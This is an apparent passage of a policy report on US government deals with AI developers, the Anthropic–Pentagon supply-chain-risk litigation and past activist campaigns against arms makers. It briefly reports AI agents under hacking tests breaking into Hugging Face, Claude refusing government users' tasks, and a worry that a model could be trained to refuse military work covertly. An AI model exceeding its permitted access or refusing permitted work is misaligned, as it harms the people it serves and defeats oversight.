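| Anthropic | $1 for a year | A one-month extension, then 40% off what agencies use |
| Google | $0.47 for a year | Two extensions, the second to 28 February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | GSA described the first term as its longest to date |

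The new OpenAI and Anthropic prices depend on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Agencies can therefore stop paying whenever they stop using the models, but they can no longer predict the bill (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). OpenAI also waived a $15 monthly fee per user and opened its offer to state, local and tribal governments (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*).

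By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products through OneGov, giving about 3.4 million people access (FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*). OpenAI says that more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT. Both figures count people with access, who may not all use the products. GSA puts the savings from the AI deals at $1.4 billion, which presumably includes tools agencies would never have bought at full price.

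### Do officials come to depend on the tools?

A company that sells software for almost nothing may expect to charge more once its customers find it hard to leave. *The coming AI reckoning* (Garland, 2026) compares the deals with the government's long reliance on Microsoft, which the Department of Veterans Affairs agreed in 2025 to pay $4.65 billion over five years. Microsoft used this strategy after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, when it offered agencies a free security upgrade. Many agencies then found it too costly to switch to a competitor and had to start paying. A former Microsoft salesperson told ProPublica that the plan "was successful beyond what any of us could have imagined" (*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*).

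Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, filed protests against the AI deals on these grounds. He argued that the $1 offers generally covered the chat window but not the programming interfaces that agencies need to build tools that work with several suppliers' models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests about federal purchasing, dismissed his case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on his argument. Chaillan had a stake in the outcome because he had founded a company that sells AI software to the government.

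Some evidence suggests that cheap deals lead to expensive ones. The Transportation Department signed a five-year, $89 million contract for Google Workspace, and executives at Google and a reseller said the OneGov discount made it possible, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. But Workspace is mainly email and documents, which are much harder to replace than a chatbot. In November 2026 GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, predicted a significant slowdown in federal AI use over the next eight to ten months as agencies began paying realistic prices (ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*). If he is right, many officials like the tools but can manage without them.

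Anthropic's experience also suggests that a company isn't protected by government agencies' dependence on its products. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, GSA ordered it removed from the government's central AI platform, although agencies had been using its models for months. GSA reversed the order only after a judge issued a preliminary injunction, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026).

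The danger for campaigners is that an agency will oppose a safety demand because meeting it would interrupt software its staff rely on. The officials who praised OneGov in FedScoop's reports talked about prices and speed. Their agencies may behave differently after several years of use, when switching suppliers would mean rebuilding their systems.

### Trust and the cost of attacking a favoured company

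Endorsement might also reassure people who are unsure about a company. Michael Rigas, then head of GSA, thanked OpenAI for its partnership and said that using AI well was critical to showing that "we are the world's AI leader". A sales team can quote that statement to a nervous customer, and the statement also ties buying a chatbot to the race argument. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, criticized officials for pursuing speed in a race without saying where it ended or who was in it.

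Lenders turned OpenAI down because they were worried about its losses, even after the president had personally presented its plans to the country. They might have answered differently if he had offered to cover those losses.

Trump has claimed Stargate as an achievement, which may make some Republicans hesitate to attack it. His endorsement did not protect the project from Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November 2026 on a campaign that supported limits on data centre construction. Two days later OpenAI promised to stop signing non-disclosure agreements with local officials, to publish building plans and noise projections before starting work, and to protect other electricity customers from the cost of cancelled projects. It also repeated an earlier promise to pay for its own power and grid upgrades, and asked lawmakers to make some of these commitments compulsory (Deutscher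 (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*).

These are real concessions, even if OpenAI chose the terms, but the company did not agree to build less. Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reports that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the same week that it would keep investing to meet demand. Trump's support may have made Stargate a more attractive target, because Democrats could oppose both the president and higher electricity bills by opposing the project.

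### The loan-guarantee quarrel

At a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 5 November 2025, Friar suggested that the government might provide a "backstop", or guarantee, to help finance the chips OpenAI needed. With a federal guarantee, taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower cannot, so the borrower pays less interest. Critics on the left and right called the idea a bailout, and within hours Friar said that she had chosen the wrong word and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

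David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. He did want to make permits and power generation easier. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions.

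But in a letter to the White House on 27 October, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers that supply the industry. Altman could fairly distinguish guarantees for factories from guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, but cheaper chips and equipment would still have helped his company.

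Sacks accepted the argument about racing China when the industry wanted fewer rules, but he rejected a bailout, even though a developer's failure might also weaken the country's position. Fewer rules had no visible cost to taxpayers. Guaranteeing the debts of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have been much harder to defend, including to Republicans.

### Investigations by Republicans

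In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who often criticises technology companies, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, Axios reported.

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the voluntary White House accord on AI safety a day earlier. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident cannot have been the original reason for it.

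Because Trump's appointees run the FTC, its inquiry is better evidence that government endorsement has limits than criticism from Democrats would be. But the inquiry could end without a penalty, and companies may find it easier to settle with a friendly administration. The FTC would show its independence by imposing a remedy that the companies had resisted.

### Are they national champions?

Airbus, the European aircraft maker, is a national champion in the strict sense, although it belongs to several nations. France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of it. They and Britain lent it money to develop new aircraft, with repayment tied to sales, so taxpayers shared the loss if a model failed. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization in 2004, and the European side defended the loans for 17 years, even after the organisation ruled that some of the support broke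 its rules.

Neither Stargate nor the $1 deals come close to this. The Trump administration is willing to own part of a company, and took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. But it has preferred to have several frontier developers compete to supply it. When GSA announced the first $1 deal, with OpenAI, it urged other American companies to follow, and three of OpenAI's main rivals soon did. The government therefore favours the industry but treats each company in it as replaceable.

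Governments also discipline companies they favour, so the FTC's inquiry does not settle the question. Some analysts cited by the AI Now Institute think Beijing used its antitrust cases against Alibaba and Tencent to align their business strategies with its industrial policy. OpenAI and its rivals still fall short of the strict definition, because the US government has not promised to keep any of them in business. Sacks made his statement when no large developer was close to collapse. OpenAI's failure would now also hurt Oracle, which has bought the chips at Abilene and is building elsewhere in the expectation that OpenAI will pay.

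## What happens to a developer that keeps limits the government rejects?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was exaggerating the dangers of AI to win rules that start-ups couldn't afford to follow. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that some fear of the technology was appropriate. Anthropic had also endorsed California's SB 53, but that law applies mainly to large developers, including Anthropic. The government was still buying from the company at the time, but less than five months later it declared Anthropic a national security risk, after a dispute over two limits on what the military could do with its Claude models.

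### The two limits

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts that neither side contested. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026, the company's usage restrictions were looser for the military than for ordinary customers. Anthropic allowed the military to conduct offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

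In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials told the company to accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Better models might eventually resolve his objection to autonomous weapons, but closing the gaps in surveillance law would require legislation.

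Anthropic could not have enforced either limit during an operation. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The limits were promises in a contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found them unacceptable.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the government, not companies, makes military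 decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The order and the designation

Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and that the government had never before publicly applied this designation to an American company. Hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon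 and lost some users over it.

Hegseth did not sign the designation until 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Anthropic told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so a defence contractor could still use Claude for other work. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the wider ban in his post, but he never withdrew it.

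### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. It sued in both on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Someone may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
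| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Judges refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

Lin's March order was a preliminary injunction, which keeps things as they are while a case continues. It covered Trump's and Hegseth's announcements as well as the designation under the 2010 law, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit judges reached the opposite result. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block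 Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

In August Lin decided the case for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that Congress had written the 2010 law to stop hidden sabotage, which does not include a supplier arguing openly over contract terms. The law also required Hegseth to explain why milder measures would fail, and he had not done so. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

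The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The difference in wording explains part of the split. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" in the 2018 law must mean malicious manipulation because the surrounding words describe sabotage. The majority held that the Pentagon did not need to show malice, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply an altered version.

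The wording cannot explain why the judges disagreed about motive, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute. Lin concluded that he was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. majority accepted that the criticism was protected speech but found that the failed negotiations, not the criticism, had caused the designation.

The judges also interpreted the same incidents differently. Katsas noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Lin wrote that in one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. majority also cited a disagreement over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. In Lin's account, one Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the operation, and Amodei then assured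 the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The D.C. majority held that the urgency of the war excused the lack of advance notice and that Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards. Lin found no urgency. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own ruling of 18 August in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held in that case that the government must normally give notice and a chance to reply before applying such a label. It is hard to see why an American supplier with a security clearance should get less warning than Hesai, unless the war justifies it.

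On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026)). Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. By 20 November the court had not announced a decision, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

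### The government's case

The government's best argument is that a military cannot depend on a supplier who reserves the right to object to lawful operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful uses of a vital system. In a sworn statement, Michael described a step that no commander would want to take in the middle of a battle. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

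Developers shape a model's behaviour during training, and outsiders can't fully inspect the result, which adds to the worry. At the hearing in May, Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A supplier with strong moral objections could in principle train its next model to refuse certain military tasks without telling anyone. Cancelling only Anthropic's own contract would also have left Claude in products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon, which gives the government a reason to want a broader measure.

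These are good reasons to prefer another supplier, but the evidence that Anthropic was dangerous is weak. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable Claude during a war, but the government abandoned that claim in court. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The subcontractor problem is more serious, but Michael left it out of his memo, and Lin thought ordinary rules on excluding contractors could deal with it.

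### Anthropic's case

Anthropic, which does not claim a right to Pentagon contracts, argues that the government went beyond choosing another supplier and punished it for speaking publicly. Michael's own memo is useful evidence for this. In it, he wrote that Anthropic had grown from a "potentially manageable" problem into an unacceptable threat, partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Trump's order also covered the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, neither of which runs military operations.

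Officials also behaved as if they trusted Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for companies the country cannot do without. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. The D.C. majority gave this conduct little weight because they thought the continued cooperation was limited.

But Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and he probably would not have carried out his threat if Amodei had signed. Anthropic had also campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its clearance. Lin replied that the limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

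Amodei's refusal most likely caused the break, but the government's anger at his public criticism better explains why it did so much more than cancel a contract. The difference may not matter to a supplier deciding whether to resist the next demand, since refusing brings both a break with the government and its anger.

### What it cost

Several agencies acted within days of Trump's post. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, the Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work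 with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic told the court that, if the measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. The company had reason to estimate high, because a large threatened loss helps justify an injunction.

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times the figure a year earlier, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The Pentagon agreement of July 2025 had been worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.6 per cent of that nine-month revenue. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, it raised $81.3 billion in one of the largest offerings on record. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

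The government cited this growth in court as proof that the designation had not damaged Anthropic's reputation. Lin rejected the argument because her injunction had blocked most of the measures since March. She was right that the figures don't show what the full ban would have done, but they do show that Anthropic could prosper under the 2018 law's designation, which the D.C. Circuit never suspended.

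The full ban in Hegseth's post could have hurt Anthropic far more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, buy from it and help to sell its models, and all three supply the Pentagon. If Hegseth had enforced the ban, each would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic. Few companies could survive losing their largest distributors. The ban was the measure most likely to have ruined Anthropic, but the government could not defend it in court.

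The military did not stop using Claude at once. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, and the Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, as Fortune (2026) reported. As much as a third therefore still ran on models from a supplier that Hegseth had called a danger to the country. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos in the spring.

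Anthropic's more lasting loss may be its position inside the Pentagon. Michael promised in May that the department would never again be "single-threaded" with one model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Even if Anthropic wins its rehearing, it would return as one of many suppliers, with less influence over how the military uses AI.

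### Anthropic's own China argument

Anthropic, which Hegseth accused of betraying American principles, had made the race argument for years, mostly to demand tighter restrictions on China but also to win military customers. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei published an essay supporting export controls on advanced chips. He argued that the controls could decide whether China would have the millions of chips needed for the most powerful systems. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies.

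Amodei used the same argument against Sacks. A week after the accusation, he replied that selling American chips to Chinese data centres threatened the US lead more than a state law that applied only to the largest developers did. In his refusal of 26 February, he pointed out that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Chip controls suit Anthropic's business, but the company also gave up paying customers, which makes its concern about China more believable than public statements alone would.

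The argument did not protect Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon. Hegseth promised to replace Claude with "a better and more patriotic service". In June the administration also imposed an export control on Anthropic's newer models. The company, which had spent years urging officials to restrict AI technology on security grounds, sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the control.

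Others have since made the race argument on Anthropic's behalf. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials told the D.C. Circuit that the company's position strengthens the American edge in AI (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). But a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own warnings about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

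### What other companies can learn

Officials can quickly withdraw government backing from a developer that refuses their terms. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, a Pentagon agreement and a government-wide sales deal, and lost the use of all three within a week or so of refusing one clause. A developer therefore cannot count on government favour to shelter it from critics, because the government can become its most dangerous critic.

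Contractors outside AI are worried too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had called the antitrust bills of 2021 a danger to national security, supported Anthropic in court. It warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the Pentagon could now apply the label to a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. The ruling concerned software that a supplier could alter, so judges might not extend it that far, but a cautious contractor may not want to take the risk.

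A company can survive the loss of state backing if it has enough other customers. No single customer provided more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. The government also still wanted Anthropic's newest model, and a judge intervened within a month. A judge might also intervene for a small firm that sells mainly to the Pentagon, but the firm would have none of the other advantages and might run out of money before the case ended.

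A break with the government can also be partial. On 29 September, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed the White House accord on AI safety, although Amodei had recently called for developers to slow down. When the company listed its shares, he promised that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He now also has to answer to public shareholders, who may find a large Pentagon contract more attractive than he did.

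## Why do arms makers withstand activist campaigns, and are AI developers like them?

Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets and missiles, got 63 per cent of its 2025 sales from the Pentagon and another 9 per cent from other parts of the US government, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*. Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and keep growing because thousands of companies were buying Claude. Arms makers seldom have that many other customers, but that also means campaigners have few customers to turn against them. Activists have tried to change arms makers since at least the 1960s, with mixed results.

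### Why arms makers are hard targets

The public cannot boycott the F-35, because only governments buy it. The fighter brought in 27 per cent of Lockheed Martin's sales in 2025. American officials say they want 2,456 of them, and a member of the public who objects has to persuade Congress.

The government also covers some of the costs that campaigners might hope to impose. Lockheed Martin can include nearly all its environmental costs in the prices it charges the government, so it does not expect them to harm it much. If officials cancel a contract because they no longer want the product, the company generally recovers what it has spent and keeps a profit on that work, whereas a company that loses shoppers gets no such compensation.

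Most employees of arms makers knew what their company made when they joined. People who object to missiles are unlikely to apply, and many of the jobs require a security clearance. Lockheed Martin hired nearly 10,800 people in 2025, so it seems to have enough willing recruits. Google's engineers, by contrast, had joined a company known for its search engine, and many were surprised to learn about Project Maven.

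Governments may also see an arms maker's survival as in their own interest. When Lockheed was close to bankruptcy in 1971, Congress guaranteed up to $250 million of its bank loans, even though a civilian airliner had caused part of the trouble. David Sacks ruled out similar help for AI companies in advance.

Hartung (2024), in *The Military Industrial Complex and Corporate Accountability*, wrote that these were "boom times for weapons contractors". He is a political scientist at the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, and he wrote the paper with a group that campaigns against large corporations. But an arms maker that depends on one government for its sales is vulnerable to political changes there. Lockheed Martin warns investors that a change in the government's priorities could seriously hurt its business. Campaigners who change what a government will buy, or what it will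 let a company export, can therefore do damage that a consumer boycott cannot.

### Dow Chemical and napalm

Dow Chemical won a government contract in 1965 to make napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns. In August 1966, Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing group, rallied at Dow's headquarters to demand that it stop, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)*. Dow replied that it had no say in how the military used its products and was doing its duty to the country. Its president, H. D. Doan, complained in a published statement that the protests fixed the company "in the public mind only as the company that makes napalm".

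Students then tried to drive Dow's recruiters off campus. At a University of Wisconsin sit-in in October 1967, police clubbed students, students threw stones, and 75 protesters and 10 officers were hurt. At Harvard, 250 students barricaded the director of a Dow laboratory in a conference room for seven hours. TIME's *Students* reported that Dow still signed up graduates at about the same pace as the year before. In May 1968 campaigners described napalm's effects to Dow's board, which voted to renew the contract.

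Napalm accounted for about half of 1 per cent of Dow's $1.6 billion in annual sales, or roughly $8 million, according to TIME's *Corporations*. Opponents had organised a national boycott of Dow's other products, which were worth far more. The directors could have given up napalm at little cost but chose not to, perhaps because they felt loyal to the government in wartime or worried about offending it. A company may therefore keep a military contract under pressure even when the contract is small.

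Dow stopped making napalm in 1969. TIME says its contract expired in May, while the Global Nonviolent Action Database says that in June it lost its bid to continue. The protests might have made Dow try less hard to win, but the database does not settle why it lost and gives the campaign only 2 out of 10. The armed forces kept using napalm after Dow stopped making it.

### General Electric and nuclear weapons

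INFACT, an American group that had run a six-year boycott of Nestlé over its business in poor countries, began campaigning against nuclear weapons makers in 1984. Its director, Kathryn Mulvey, told Multinational Monitor that it started a boycott of General Electric (GE) on 12 June 1986. INFACT wanted GE to stop making nuclear arms and to promote weapons less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*. Labour unions, religious groups, health associations and some of GE's own shareholders supported the boycott.

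GE was an unusual weapons maker because it also sold light bulbs, kitchen appliances and hospital equipment. The United Methodist Church joined INFACT's boycott, and Safeway and Target began stocking other companies' bulbs, according to Corporate Accountability's *Boycott stops GE's nuclear weapons business* (1993). INFACT also claimed to be persuading hospitals to buy scanners from GE's competitors. A hospital or supermarket chain buys far more than a household, so the campaign could take substantial orders from GE without persuading millions of people. *Deadly Deception*, INFACT's film about GE, won an Academy Award in March 1992 and brought the boycott national publicity, as Diagnostic Imaging's *Oscar kicks up GE boycott effort* (1992) reported.

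In November 1992 GE agreed to sell its aerospace division, which made its nuclear weapons components, to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion and two seats on the buyer's board. INFACT ended its boycott of GE the following April. In *General Electric on parole*, Burch (1993) called the sale a grassroots success but noted that GE had not yet met two of the campaign's key demands.

The business press explained the sale differently. Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*, reported that the sale surprised industry analysts, but people who followed GE thought it typical of a company that readily sold businesses that did not meet its criteria. The Cold War had ended, and an analyst quoted in *Martin Marietta Buying GE Aerospace Unit* expected defence spending to fall by 5 per cent in real terms within five years. He said many companies were either leaving the industry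 or buying a bigger part of what was left.

GE's aerospace division was profitable when GE sold it. In 1991 it made $655 million on revenue of $5.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Martin Marietta Reportedly to Acquire Part of GE Aerospace Division* (1992). That was about 9 per cent of GE's total revenue of roughly $60 billion, so GE could leave without much disruption and get a good price. The boycott may have made the division less attractive to keep, but in a growing defence market GE might have kept it anyway. Corporate Accountability, as INFACT is now called, says on its website that it "won", but the evidence better fits the more modest claim in its paper with Hartung, that the boycott "helped".

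The work continued under Martin Marietta, which merged with Lockheed in 1995 to form Lockheed Martin. The campaign had helped move the production of weapons parts from a company that sold light bulbs to one that shoppers could not boycott.

### Textron and cluster bombs

A cluster bomb scatters smaller bombs over a wide area, and some can fail to explode at first, then kill civilians months or years later. A 2008 treaty bans these weapons, but the United States and Russia did not sign it. Textron, which also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, was the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs.

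Textron sold its cluster weapon, the CBU-105, largely to foreign governments. American rules required them to use it only against clearly defined military targets, and no more than 1 per cent of the bomblets were supposed to fail. Human Rights Watch found in 2015 and 2016 that a Saudi-led coalition was using cluster weapons in civilian areas of Yemen, and that the CBU-105 did not always meet the standard. The group's *Statement during Open Society Foundations event* (2016) credits Bob Plain, a reporter in Providence, Rhode Island, where Textron has its headquarters, with interesting local activists in the company's part in the war.

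On 27 May 2016 the US government blocked further transfers of the weapon to Saudi Arabia. Textron announced at the end of August that it would stop making the weapon. In a regulatory filing quoted by Inside Defense, the company said that orders had fallen and that foreign sales needed approval from the executive branch and Congress, which "the current political environment" had made difficult to obtain.

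The Textron campaign is the clearest success of the four, because the company itself said it had lost sales because of politics. The treaty probably helped even though Washington had rejected it. More than 100 countries had renounced cluster bombs, so few governments would buy them and American officials had to defend each sale. Textron could also leave the market easily because it had other businesses. But the US government kept its own stocks and sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023.

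### Elbit Systems and the British state

Palestine Action, a group founded in 2020, has attacked the British sites of Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms maker, to force it out of Britain. The group's members have occupied buildings, destroyed equipment and sometimes used violence. These methods can raise an arms maker's costs without affecting its customers.

Elbit has sold or closed several British operations. In January 2022 it sold a business in Oldham for £9 million after 18 months of protests. The company called this restructuring, while activists said they had forced the sale (Left Foot Forward, *Victory in Oldham*, 2022). In 2025 a site near Bristol where activists had held dozens of protests also appeared to have closed (The Irish Times, *Israeli arms manufacturer closes UK facility targeted by Palestine Action*, 2025). Sources at Elbit denied that protests were the reason, telling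 Ynet (*Britain*) that work there had stopped more than a year earlier for commercial reasons and that another site in the area was operating normally.

The best evidence that the protests did harm comes from Elite KL, an Elbit subsidiary in the West Midlands. When its operating profit fell by 75 per cent in 2022, it cited higher security costs caused by the protests, according to Arab News' *Israel’s biggest arms producer closes UK factory targeted by Palestine Action*. Elbit sold it in 2024, and the new owners promised to cancel its defence contracts. Elbit's British business as a whole went from a profit of $5.1 million in 2023 to a loss of $6.3 million in 2024.

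The parent company still grew. Its revenue rose 16 per cent to $7.9 billion in 2025, its net income was $534 million, and it had a record order backlog of $28.1 billion, according to Ynet's *Elbit reports record backlog as war drives demand for defense systems*. Wars increased the demand for weapons by much more than protesters in Britain could reduce it.

The British government banned Palestine Action under terrorism law in July 2025, after activists broke into an air force base and caused £7 million of damage to aircraft. Anyone who joins the group or invites support for it can go to prison for up to 14 years. A campaign group cited in The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026) said police had arrested about 4,200 people by early November 2026. The United States designated Palestine Action a terrorist organisation in August 2026.

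The High Court ruled in February 2026 that the ban on Palestine Action was disproportionate and interfered substantially with free expression and assembly, but the Court of Appeal upheld it in June, as ABC News' *UK’s ban on Palestine Action was lawful, Court of Appeal says* (2026) reported. Lawyers for Huda Ammori, a co-founder, told the Supreme Court in November that only three of the group's 385 actions met the legal definition of terrorism, and those only because they damaged property. The government replied that serious property damage can be terrorism even without violence against people. The court had not ruled by 3 December.

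Prosecutors have also brought ordinary criminal cases. In February 2026 six activists charged over a raid on an Elbit factory near Bristol were acquitted of aggravated burglary, according to *Protesters cleared of Elbit Systems aggravated burglary* (2026) by Garden Court Chambers, whose barristers represented four of them. In June a judge jailed four activists over the same raid, in which one of them fractured a police officer's spine with a sledgehammer. On 3 December another court found eight people guilty of burglary and criminal damage at Instro Precision, an Elbit subsidiary in Kent.

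The ban is the strongest legal protection in any of these cases, because it makes even supporting the campaigners a crime. But the government imposed it after an attack on its own air base, and justified it by citing sabotage that few AI campaigners have considered. A lawful boycott of a chatbot would give the government much weaker grounds for a ban.

### Whether divestment hurts

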